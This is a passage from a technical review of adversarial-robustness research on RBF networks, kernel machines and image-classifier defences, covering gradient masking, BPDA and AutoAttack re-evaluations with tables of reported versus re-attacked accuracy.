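Lowering σ makes a unit steeper near its centre and flatter far away. The table shows both effects and the distance at which the response falls to one half.

| σ | Steepest slope | Response is one half at distance | Slope at squared distance 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.11 | 6.3 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.8 | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.4 | 1.36 | 0.5 | 0 (underflow) |

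Steeper slopes can make a network less robust. Suppose one unit with a weight of 1 supports the right class, the best wrong class has a constant score of 0.5, and the image lies on the unit's centre. The class changes when the response falls below one half, which happens at a distance r of about 6.3 for σ = 58 but only 0.5 for σ = 0.4. An attack with a budget of 1.0 can therefore change the class only for σ = 0.4. The slope is easy to follow near the centre, so a gradient attack that starts slightly off the centre should find the error.

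For an image at a distance of about 7 from the centres, lowering σ mainly makes the attack harder. In the example with two equal units, r stayed at 1.25 for every temperature, but the gradient pointed in a useful direction only when the units were wide. A network trained or adjusted to have narrower units can therefore lose exact robust accuracy on images near its centres while its attack score rises on images farther away.

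## Experiments on RBF units, RBF layers and kernel machines

The belief that RBF models resist attack dates from 2014, and most of the experiments supporting it used attacks much weaker than AutoAttack. Goodfellow and colleagues began with a shallow RBF network. Later researchers varied the units' width, distance measure and input features.

### Linear units and inputs far from the data

A linear unit's output keeps growing as an input moves in the direction of the unit's weights, even if the input no longer resembles anything in the training data. An RBF unit's output falls towards zero instead. Goodfellow and colleagues described a trade-off between the two. A linear unit responds to unusual examples of its class but also to many inputs outside it, while an RBF unit rarely responds to inputs outside its class but misses many examples within it.

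One experiment used 10,000 images of pure noise, with each pixel drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model made an error if it gave any digit a probability above one half. The RBF network made no errors, while a linear classifier erred on 59.8% of the images and a maxout network, a deep network built from piecewise linear units, erred on 98.35%.

That perfect result follows almost directly from the formula. Such a noise image has a squared length of about 784, and its squared distance from any centre is at least about the same. A unit with σ = 58 would output roughly one millionth. The experiment confirms that RBF networks have low confidence on noise, but it doesn't show how they respond to images close to a real digit.

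The one-step attack left the RBF network with an error rate of 55.4%, while the maxout network erred on 89.4% of the images made to attack it, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The RBF network's average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, which is possible only if its ten probabilities don't have to add up to 1, since otherwise the highest could never be below 10%. A system that rejected uncertain answers could have caught many of these errors. But the attack was designed only to raise the loss on the right digit, and an attacker who also wanted a confident wrong answer might have got one.

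The attack suited the linear classifier much better than the RBF network. For a linear model with two classes, one step along the signs of the gradient is the worst perturbation the L∞ budget allows. An RBF network's gradient changes along that step, and a step of 0.25 in every pixel is up to 7 long in the L2 norm. Repeated steps would probably have made the network misclassify many more images. A closely related model, GLVQ with one prototype per digit, scored only 2% in 2019 under stronger attacks and a slightly larger budget of 0.3. Goodfellow and colleagues give no clean error rate for the RBF network, so some of the 55.4% may be images that it misclassified without an attack.

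Their other experiment used adversarial examples made for the maxout network. Among those that fooled it, the RBF network chose the same wrong digit 16.0% of the time, or 54.3% when counting only images that both models got wrong. Two models that err independently would agree on one of nine wrong digits about 11% of the time. In the same comparison, the RBF network matched the linear classifier's answer 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that the RBF network also behaves in a partly linear way. Dividing 16.0% by 54.3% gives the RBF network an error rate of about 29% on the images that fooled the maxout network. Examples made with the RBF network's own gradients produced a higher error rate, 55.4%, so those gradients helped the attacker, assuming that both tests used the same budget.

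### Kernel width in support vector machines

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied the effect of narrowing the units in support vector machines with Gaussian kernels. These units are centred on selected training images called support vectors. They describe the width of the units by γ = 1/σ.

Han and Rubinstein attacked the classifier by gradient descent on its score, a method they credit to Biggio and colleagues. They rescaled each gradient so that the most affected pixel changed by 5 to 10 of the 255 grey levels in the first step and by more in later steps. An attack succeeded if the machine misclassified the image within 30 steps. The table shows the results for a machine that separates threes from fours. The last column gives the share of support vectors that have a support vector of the other digit within a distance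 of 2√σ.

| σ | Clean accuracy (%) | Threes turned into fours (%) | Support vectors with a near opponent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 100 |
| 20 | 99.5 | 53.4 | 61.7 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 14.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 99.8 | 5.3 | 0.1 |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, but the attack goes from always succeeding to almost always failing. Han and Rubinstein inferred that a model is more secure when the support vectors of different classes lie far apart relative to the kernel width. The same results could also occur because the attack searches in the wrong direction. At a distance of 2√σ, a unit's response is e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. If the nearest four is farther away than that, the gradient points away from the nearby threes instead of towards the fours, as in the earlier example with two narrow units. Rescaling the gradient makes the steps long enough but doesn't correct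 their direction.

The size of the steps also suggests that the attack failed. Thirty steps in one direction can move a pixel by more than twice the full range from black to white, which is enough for an attacker to turn any three into a four. The 5.3% success rate therefore can't mean that the other threes have no adversarial examples.

Han and Rubinstein confirmed this for machines that distinguish all ten digits by designing a second attack. If f₁ is the highest class score and f₂ the second highest, the new attack lowers the ratio f₁/f₂. The gradient of this ratio is

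(f₁/f₂) · (∇f₁/f₁ − ∇f₂/f₂),

and when both scores are positive, the second factor is the gradient of log f₁ − log f₂. The attack therefore follows the logarithms of the scores, which also gave the right direction in the two-unit example. At σ = 2, ordinary gradient descent had succeeded on about 24% of the images. The ratio attack succeeded on all 800 that the researchers tried, and it did so on every machine they tested with σ between 0.1 and 100.

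The pixel changes in the successful perturbations added up to about 18 on average, slightly less than the 19 to 21 that the same attack needed against linear machines, so the narrow kernels seem to have given no real protection. Attacks on a substitute model support this. Adversarial examples made with the ratio attack on one narrow machine fooled another, trained on different images, in 65% to 72% of cases. An attacker with no access to the target therefore succeeded almost three times as often as one who followed the target's own gradients.

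Han and Rubinstein point out that attacking the difference f₁ − f₂ has the same flaw as ordinary gradient descent, because both scores can fall while their order stays the same. AutoAttack's gradient attacks all use such differences or cross-entropy, so they could also fail on narrow units. The RBF network in the AAAI study started training at σ = 58, where the 2017 results are mixed. Gradient descent turned at least 94.5% of threes into fours at σ = 40 and above, but only 68.9% of twos into ones at σ = 50.

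Some of the resistance may be real when changes to the image are tightly limited. In another test, Han and Rubinstein allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.3 and all changes together by at most 39.2. Gradient descent then turned only 34.5% of threes into fours at σ = 100, where it had previously always succeeded. It still succeeded less often on the narrower machines, at 18.8% for σ = 20 and 12.5% for σ = 8. The researchers didn't repeat the ratio attack under these limits, but it can't work on their two-class machines anyway, because the two scores are always equal and opposite.

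The ratio attack is also less reliable when f₂ is negative, because lowering the ratio doesn't always bring the input closer to being misclassified. If f₁ is 1 and f₂ is −0.5, the ratio is −2. The attack can lower it to −4 by raising f₂ to −0.25, which brings the input closer to being misclassified, or by raising f₁ to 2, which moves it further away. On a second set of digits, where f₂ was always negative, the attack's success rate was only 71.2%, though this was still higher than the 38.2% for gradient descent.

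Han and Rubinstein also attacked an RBF network with 600 units, trained on 10,000 digits. Gradient descent succeeded on 79.9% of the images and the ratio attack, again with negative second scores, on 74.1%. The network also misclassified 61% to 69% of the adversarial examples made for the support vector machines. These tests had no fixed L2 budget, so the results don't contradict an attack score of 61.9% at ε = 1.0. But they show that an attacker can use ordinary gradients to find adversarial examples for most images on a larger RBF network.

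### Units that look at the largest pixel difference

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues had also tried to build deep networks from RBF-like units. Every version that was nonlinear enough to resist attack had a high error rate even on its training images. de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, found a way to train such networks by changing both the unit and the gradient. His unit, called RBFI, responds with

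exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²),

where xᵢ is a pixel, wᵢ the same pixel of the centre and uᵢ a learned scale for it. The response depends only on the largest scaled difference, whereas an ordinary RBF unit adds up the squared differences of all pixels.

This makes a large difference under an L∞ budget. If every uᵢ equals u, an attacker who changes all 784 pixels by ε can change the largest scaled difference by only uε, but can change the scaled L2 distance by 28uε. The steepest slope of an RBFI unit is √(2/e)·u, or about 2.6 for u = 3, the highest value de Alfaro normally allowed. (He gives the slope as (2/e)·u², which is too high at u = 3, but his conclusion that it doesn't grow with the number of pixels is correct.)

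The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of three four-layer networks on MNIST. All three were trained on ordinary images, and the attacks had an L∞ budget of 0.3.

| Units | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | Ten-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 67.4 |
| Sigmoid | 96.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 38.8 |
| RBFI | 97.0 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

ReLU units are the piecewise linear units in most modern networks, and sigmoid units are an older, S-shaped kind. The PGD column shows that something was wrong with that attack, which casts doubt on RBFI's seemingly overwhelming lead over both. The ten-step attack proves that almost none of the ReLU network's images are robust at this budget. Yet PGD, which is supposed to be the strongest of the three attacks, failed on about two thirds of them, even with 100 steps and 20 random starts.

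de Alfaro explains that the sign-based attacks move every pixel by the full step, while his PGD mainly moved the pixels with the largest gradients. An attack that misses about 67 of every 100 images on a ReLU network can't give much support to a score of 93.3% on a new type of network. He describes the PGD scores himself as upper bounds and argues that they still allow a comparison, since every network faced the same attack. That would be true only if the attack lost equally much on each network.

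It is also unclear which gradients the attacks followed. The true gradient of a maximum involves only the largest term, so each first-layer unit passes a gradient back to only one pixel. With 512 such units, at least 272 of the 784 pixels have a gradient of zero, and a sign attack does not change them. The exponential also has flat regions far from the centre. Training with true gradients reached only about 86% clean accuracy.

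De Alfaro reached 97% by training with what he calls pseudogradients. He computed the network's outputs as usual, but when calculating gradients he replaced the derivative of e⁻ᶻ, which is −e⁻ᶻ, with −1/√(1 + z). At z = 10 the true derivative is about 0.00005 in size and the replacement about 0.3. He also passed part of the gradient to every pixel whose term was close to the maximum.

He built these replacements into the software functions that define the units. An attack that used the same software to compute the gradient with respect to the image would therefore have used a pseudogradient too, unless he switched the replacements off, and the paper doesn't mention that he did. Pseudogradients might help an attacker cross flat regions, but following them may not raise the loss, because they aren't its true slope. The attacks aren't a convincing test whether the replacements were on or off.

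*A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold, 2019) later renamed the units MWD, for "max of weighted distance", and proved limits on their outputs. Suppose u is 3 for every pixel, and the image differs from the centre by at most 0.1 in any pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.2 can raise the largest difference to 0.3, which lowers the response to e^(−0.81), or 0.44, or remove all the differences, which raises it to 1. The response therefore stays between 0.44 and 1, however many pixels the attacker changes.

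For units in the first layer, this calculation gives the exact range, because the attacker can choose each pixel separately. The limits are looser in later layers, because the method treats the outputs of earlier units as independent although they all come from the same image. Agrawal and colleagues still proved an accuracy above 83% on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.2, while attacks at the same budget reduced a ReLU network's accuracy to below 5%. The MWD network's training included no attacked images, so a network of distance-based units can resist L∞ perturbations without robustness training. Because the 83% figure is proven, it does not depend on an attack failing to find adversarial images that exist.

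However, the design itself was meant to make the network robust. In 2018, de Alfaro found that raising the upper limit on u from 3 to 10 made the network less resistant to PGD, and that penalizing steep slopes restored most of the lost resistance. The plain RBF network in the AAAI study has no comparable limit on how narrow its units can become.

The MNIST data also helped. Goodfellow and colleagues note that its pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so a classifier should be able to ignore changes of up to about 0.25 in each pixel. De Alfaro chose the limit of 3 with this in mind. With that limit, a change of 0.3 is just large enough to roughly halve a unit's response.

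The proof also doesn't extend to the L2 budgets in the AAAI study. With an L2 budget of 1.0, the attacker can turn one pixel from black to white. If that pixel has a scale of 3 and the image matched the centre exactly, the unit's response falls from 1 to e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001. An ordinary RBF unit with σ = 58 would still respond with 0.98. Each kind of unit is least sensitive to perturbations in the norm it uses to measure distance, so success under one norm is weak evidence of success under the other.

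### RBF layers on deep features

The digit recogniser LeNet5, published in 1998, ended in a layer of RBF units, which compared features from a deep network with a stored pattern for each class. Linear layers later replaced RBF layers, partly because they were easier to train. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) revived the idea and added a reject option.

In their version, a small convolutional network turns the image into ten features, and each digit has its own learned distance in that feature space. The digit with the smallest distance wins. If even the smallest distance is above a threshold, the model gives no answer. For each training image, the main loss is

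d(right) + Σ max(0, λ − d(wrong)),

where the sum runs over the nine wrong digits. It pulls the right distance towards zero and pushes each wrong one up to at least λ. The best version had a clean accuracy of 99.22% without rejection, compared with 99.06% for the same convolutional network with a linear output layer.

Habib Zadeh and colleagues attacked the first 100 test images using a standard software package with its default settings. They set the rejection threshold so that clean accuracy fell to either 98% or 95%, and counted a rejected image as a failed attack. The model rejected most of the images that untargeted attacks produced. Those attacks only lower the score of the right digit, so they tend to push the image away from every class. An attacker who knew about the threshold would instead aim for the region of a wrong class.

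Counting rejection as a successful defence makes sense if a person can check the rejected images. But robust accuracy is a stricter measure that requires the right answer, so the model fails whenever a small perturbation makes it reject a digit it had classified correctly.

Targeted attacks, which try to produce a particular wrong digit, gave mixed results. An iterated sign attack fooled the Deep-RBF network on an average of 3.9 of the nine possible targets per image, compared with only 1.0 for the ordinary convolutional network. But it changed the images much more when attacking the Deep-RBF network, by an average L2 length of about 4.9 compared with 1.4. An ordinary network should be easy to push towards far more than one wrong digit, so the attack's default settings were probably too weak for either model.

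The strongest attack in the study, L-BFGS, searches for a small perturbation that makes the model classify the image as the target digit. The table gives the average L2 length of these perturbations, converted from the root mean square pixel changes in the paper. Some models were trained on images with random noise added.

| Model | Rejection threshold set for | Average L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | no rejection | 1.4 |
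| Convolutional network, noise | no rejection | 2.1 |
| Deep-RBF | 98% accuracy | 2.0 |
| Deep-RBF | 95% accuracy | 1.8 |
| Deep-RBF, noise | 98% accuracy | 3.2 |
| Deep-RBF, noise | 95% accuracy | 3.0 |

Fooling Deep-RBF took perturbations about one and a half times as long as fooling the ordinary network did, both with and without noise. Some images changed so much that Habib Zadeh and colleagues thought they might fool a person too. That suggests some real resistance, but the figures can't be the average lengths of the smallest successful perturbations for a fixed set of images. The 98% and 95% versions are the same network with different thresholds. Any image that fools the stricter version also fools the more lenient one, so tightening the threshold can't make the smallest successful perturbation shorter. Yet the reported averages fall when the threshold is tightened. Either L-BFGS missed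 shorter perturbations or it succeeded on different sets of images.

The researchers also found that few adversarial examples made for the ordinary network fooled Deep-RBF. It misclassified 0.55% of those found by L-BFGS and rejected another 2.2%. But a second convolutional network, trained with noise, misclassified only 2.2% of the same examples. Perturbations this small and specific to one model rarely fool another, so Deep-RBF's low error rate is weak evidence that the RBF layer adds robustness.

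### Distances behind an unconstrained network

An RBF or prototype layer can be robust in feature space while the whole model is not, because the network before it may turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features. Khan and colleagues state that if the network stretches distances around an image by at most a factor of L, and the layer after it tolerates any feature change up to ε, then the whole model tolerates any pixel change up to ε/L. For example, if ε is 1.5 and L is 10, the model tolerates any pixel change up to 0.15. Without a known limit on how much the network stretches distances, tolerance in feature space does not guarantee any tolerance to pixel changes.

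The same reasoning applies to the prototype classifier that Voráček and Hein placed on deep features. Khan and colleagues report that it reached a clean accuracy of 80.3% and a certified robust accuracy of 40.5% on CIFAR-10, while an adversarially trained network scored 9.8% under attack. But both robustness figures are for perturbations measured with LPIPS, a distance between the features that a deep network computes for two images. The certificate is valid for that distance and doesn't imply any particular robust accuracy for an L2 budget in pixels.

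Khan and colleagues trained small convolutional networks that reduce each MNIST image to 16 features. They trained some with a penalty on stretching and some without, then froze the networks and compared an ordinary linear layer, a linear support vector machine and GLVQ as output layers. Under PGD with a budget of 0.20, GLVQ behind a network trained with the penalty was 52.9% accurate. Accuracy collapsed for all the models trained without the penalty, including the one with GLVQ. The budget is almost certainly measured in L∞, since even the linear model withstood L2 perturbations averaging 0.91.

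GLVQ on raw pixels has substantial exact robust accuracy at moderate perturbation budgets, so this result shows that a prototype layer guarantees little robustness when an unconstrained network precedes it. None of the three output layers is an RBF layer, but the argument about stretching concerns the preceding network, so it applies whichever output layer is used.

The score of 52.9% is only an upper limit on exact robust accuracy. The penalty is computed by adding random noise to each training image and measuring how far the features move. Random noise moves an image only slightly in any given direction, so this measurement may miss the direction in which the network stretches distances most, which is the one an attacker would look for. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that simply adding noise to the training images was ineffective. It left a maxout network with an error rate of 86%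 to 90% under the one-step attack, compared with 89% without noise. Khan and colleagues get more from noise by penalizing the stretching directly, but they say that their robustness is empirical and not certified.

Their training procedure may also exaggerate the collapse of GLVQ. They trained each network with a linear output layer and added the prototypes only after freezing the network, so nothing in training pushed a network without the penalty to arrange the digits by distance. Habib Zadeh and colleagues trained their network and its RBF layer together, and fooling that model did take larger perturbations than fooling the ordinary one. The shallow RBF network in the AAAI study avoids the problem because it compares raw pixels with its centres. Its L is therefore 1, and any loss of robustness has to come from its temperatures and weights.

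## Repeat attacks on other high-scoring models

Models that score well against attacks often score lower when other researchers attack them. In the best-known example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-attacked nine defences from a single conference in 2018. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Later studies found similar failures. A score from a weak attack can usually fall further than one from AutoAttack, such as the RBF network's 61.9%.

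### Nine defences from one conference

The nine papers were all those at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proving it. Athalye and his co-authors used the data and the type of attacker that each paper specified, so a successful attack contradicted that paper's claim.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences that failed, shows how the attackers' main technique works. It replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel leaves the row the same unless the value crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attackers used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but replaced its steps with a ramp when they worked backwards to find the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong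 but good enough to find adversarial examples.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the network unchanged on the forward pass but uses a differentiable approximation of some or all of it to compute the gradient. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security," which introduced BPDA, notes that it can also improve the gradients of a network that is already differentiable. An attacker could, for example, compute an RBF network's gradient as if its units were wider than they are.

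For defences that make random choices, the attackers averaged the gradient over many draws. One defence resizes each photograph at random and pads it with zeros. Its designers had tested it against a few fixed resizing patterns and dismissed an attack over more of them as computationally impossible. Averaging reduced its accuracy to zero. Another defence switches off parts of the network at random. Its designers had tested it against only a single gradient step, and averaging over ten draws at every step reduced its accuracy to zero as well.

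The table compares some of the original scores with those after the new attacks. The colour photographs in ImageNet are larger than those in CIFAR-10. Adversarial training means training on attacked images.

| Defence | Data | L∞ budget | Original score (%) | New score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 80 | 30 |
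| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46 | 9 |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 16 | 15 |

The defence in the last row is one of the two that withstood the repeat attacks. The other, the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Both train on attacked images. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, because the encoding's designers had trained the network against their own, weaker attack.

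The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with a similar one from an image generator before classifying it. Some of the generator's own images are adversarial examples, so the defense would fail if it always found the closest match. In practice, its search is imperfect and also alters the attacker's images, and the attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

### The 2020 re-evaluations

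Two years later, Croce and Hein compared AutoAttack's results on 49 deterministic models with the scores in the original papers. AutoAttack gave a lower score for 48 of them. For the other model, AutoAttack's score was 0.03 points higher, but its designers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. The score fell by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight of those.

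Most of the falls, however, were small. The median among the 46 models in the paper's main table is about 4 points. Some of the smallest differences may arise because a few of the original papers used only part of the test set. The six models tested with L2 budgets, the kind used in the AAAI study, lost between 0.1 and 6.8 points.

The largest fall in the table was for an MNIST model by Taghanaki and colleagues, which uses radial basis units inside a deep network as a defence. Its accuracy under attack fell from a reported 64.25% to zero at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The cross-entropy attack left it at 30.5%, but Square Attack and the attack with the scale-free loss each reduced it to zero. Radial basis units therefore don't always protect a model against AutoAttack, at least under L∞.

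AutoAttack can also come very close to a network's true robust accuracy. One MNIST network had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at the same budget. Its designers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, at most 0.64 points above the true value.

Another model's layers keep only their largest outputs and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch different outputs on and off. The black-box Square Attack was the most effective single attack on this model, leaving an accuracy of 20.4%. The two PGD versions left 40.0% and 32.3%, and FAB broke none of the images that the model classified correctly. The full suite lowered accuracy to 18.5%, compared with a reported 52.4%.

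In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated this model and twelve other defences from leading conferences. Nearly all of the papers presenting these defences had included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular model, whereas almost no defence papers did so in 2017. But the designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The new attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. They reduced most of the defended models to the accuracy of an undefended one.

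### Tailored attacks after AutoAttack

The drops in score in 2018 and 2020 mostly show that the designers' own attacks were too weak. The RBF network is more comparable to a model that had already been tested with AutoAttack when someone designed a stronger attack against it.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) gives a rough idea of how often this makes a difference. It describes a program that builds an attack for each model from known components. On 10 of 24 defences, the program's attacks found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, they were about as strong as AutoAttack or somewhat stronger. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, allows for such cases by listing both the AutoAttack score and the best known estimate for each model, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed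 Attack Ensembles* (2022).

The accuracy of a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" fell much further. The defence does not need adversarial training. Its designers gave the network copies of each image at several resolutions, with random noise added, and collected predictions from several of its layers. A rule called CrossMax then rescaled these predictions and used the third-highest score for each class. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the model with the designers' code and attacked it on 100 test images at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, as they improved the attack.

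| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD through a version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs in 100 classes. On both collections, removing CrossMax gave the largest or second-largest single improvement to the attack. The attackers replaced it with a plain average, made adversarial examples for that simpler model, and tested them on the real one. The simpler model had useful gradients and was similar enough to the real one for the examples to work on both.

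The designers had also cited the appearance of the attack images as evidence of robustness, but this turned out to be poor evidence. When they started from a blank image and changed it to raise the model's score for "cat", cat-like shapes appeared, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful. However, following a gradient can produce a recognisable cat after a large change to the image and still fail to find the smallest change that causes an error.

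### A front end that hides gradients

The most detailed study of such a failure is *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024). The researchers put a small convolutional network, the front end, before an ordinary image classifier, the backbone. The front end was a standard design for removing noise from images. Its skip connection adds the original image to its output, and in the trained models the image reached the backbone almost unchanged.

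They froze the backbone and trained only the front end, on PGD-attacked images. This would normally count as adversarial training, but it lasted at most one pass through the data, with a learning rate of around one millionth. Real adversarial training of such models takes dozens of passes and changes the whole network. Because the front end was trained on attacked images, the models are not "non-robustified" in the AAAI study's sense, although the backbone alone usually was.

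An ordinary ResNet-18, a common image network, had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. With the front end added, its accuracy was 88% under PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. But when the researchers computed the gradient from the backbone alone, accuracy dropped to zero again. Nearly all of the backbone's adversarial examples still worked on the full model, so the full model's gradient was evidently a poor guide to finding them.

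It is less clear why such a small change to the network had this effect. The researchers found no numerical anomalies, only gradient values 10 to 100 times more extreme than without the front end.

Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced the same model's accuracy to 1%. To defeat it, the researchers combined three models and picked one at random for every query. The attack keeps any change that improves the loss, but with a random ensemble the loss can also improve because a different model answered. The ensemble's accuracy under Square Attack was 74%, and an ensemble without front ends scored 76%. Croce and Hein had changed Square Attack to average 20 answers before each decision in their own tests of randomized defences, but the 2024 study apparently used it without this averaging.

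The next table compares single models with ensembles on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The first two entries use ResNet-18 backbones with ordinary training. The others use backbones adversarially trained at a small budget of 2/255. For the ensembles, the AutoAttack column combines Square Attack with gradient attacks averaged over 20 draws. All values are percentages.

| Model with front end | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Attack that bypasses the front end |
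|---|---|---|---|
| Single, ordinary backbone | 91 | 1 | 0 |
| Ensemble, ordinary backbones | 91 | 70 | 3 |
| Single, adversarially trained backbone | 95.2 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Ensemble, adversarially trained backbones | 94.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |

In the last row, the margin of error is 2.5 points for the 90.8% and 3.6 points for the 18.2%. This ensemble therefore kept a little accuracy under the adaptive attack, probably because its backbones were adversarially trained. The ensembles that lost nearly all their accuracy had ordinary backbones and had scored between 60% and 74% under AutoAttack.

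Random choice alone doesn't explain the high scores. Plain PGD reduced an ensemble of three ResNet-18 models without front ends to 2% accuracy, since an adversarial example for one usually fooled the others too. The researchers then trained ensembles of three quite different networks, also without front ends. PGD was less effective against these, but AutoAttack reduced one ensemble to 29%, slightly below the average accuracy of its members under PGD. AutoAttack failed badly only when the gradients were masked and the model also picked a random member to answer. Averaging the gradient over several draws doesn't help if every member's gradient is misleading.

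The RBF network gives the same answer every time, so the single models are the better comparison. Square Attack corrected the evaluation when the backbone had ordinary training, but not when it had adversarial training. In the adversarial case, the full standard suite gave a score of 41.0%, although the exact robust accuracy was at most about 15%. With stronger adversarial training of the backbone, the score was still at least 17 to 24 percentage points too high. The researchers noticed that adversarial training made Square Attack less effective, but they don't explain why. All their attacks used L∞ budgets, and Square Attack could be an even weaker safeguard at the L2 budgets of the AAAI study.

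### Models trained for other purposes

Differentially private training is meant to limit what a finished model can reveal about any single training example, whereas the defences so far were meant to resist attacks. At every step it caps the length of each example's gradient at a set value, the clipping limit, and adds random noise. Tursynbek and colleagues had reported that some private networks also resisted gradient attacks better than ordinary ones.

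Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested this on MNIST with two small convolutional networks. When one of them was trained with a clipping limit of 10 and high noise, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never fooled the network on every image. But the Boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label, fooled it on almost all of them with small perturbations.

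The table shows results for this network. The second and third columns give the share of correctly classified images on which the Boundary attack fooled the network at two L2 budgets. The last column gives the size of the perturbations that Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack used to fool the network on every image.

| Training | Broken at ε = 1.0 (%) | Broken at ε = 2.0 (%) | L2 size, gradient attack |
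|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1 | 83.2 | 1.20 |
| Private, clipping limit 1, noise 1.3 | 21.6 | 70.9 | 1.37 |
| Private, clipping limit 10, noise 2 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 0.29 |
| Private, clipping limit 5, noise 2 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 1.34 |
| Private, clipping limit 7, noise 2 | 82.7 | 99.8 | 1.82 |

Boenisch and her co-authors chose the settings in the last two rows to show how strong the masking could become. The network with a clipping limit of 7 looks the most robust of the five under the gradient attack, but the Boundary attack broke 82.7% of its images within a budget of 1.0 and nearly all within 2.0. If the sizes in the last column are averages, the gradient attack must have missed many shorter perturbations. The Boundary attack's results imply that the true average is at most about 1.2, even if the few unbroken images need the largest possible perturbation. Most of this network's gradients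 were zero, and the rest were extremely large.

The 95.3% in the fourth row establishes that at most about 5% of the images that this private network classifies correctly are robust at a budget of 1.0. The ordinary network's 19.1% doesn't prove that it is more robust.

Of the repeat attacks, this one comes closest to the AAAI study's conditions. It uses the same data, norm and budget, and the models are fairly small and were not trained for robustness. AutoAttack has no attack that relies on labels alone, although its Square Attack might also have succeeded here. The effect also varied with the network's design, as the second design, trained in the same ways, showed no such plateau under PGD.

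Croce and Hein's tests of randomized models also included JEM, which learns both to classify images and to generate them. Grathwohl and colleagues (2020) reported considerable robustness as a by-product of this training. At an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one version from a reported 47.6% to 9.9%. At half that budget, AutoAttack reduced it from 72.6% to 48.0%, whereas an ordinary network has almost no accuracy left. The reported robustness was too high, but JEM's training may still have produced some of it.

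### Errors in the attacks themselves

Attacks can also be weak because of bugs in their code. *AttackBench* (2024) gives each gradient attack the same number of queries and measures how close it comes to the best solution. The comparison revealed bugs that kept many attacks from finding better solutions, or from running at all. When a downloaded copy of a well-known attack fails, the cause may therefore be a bug rather than the model's robustness.

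Mistakes can also make an attack look too strong. The first version of the report on "Ensemble everything everywhere" overstated the attack's success because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The attack ran in several stages, and the program measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Stanislav Fort, who co-designed the defence, found the error. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the original data.

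Researchers disagree about how far they can automate this work. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. The 2021 program is partial evidence against this, because it assembled tailored attacks automatically, though only from known components. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write working attacks on published image defences without help. If they can, a second attack on a model such as the RBF network would take much less human effort.

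### How far the record applies to RBF networks

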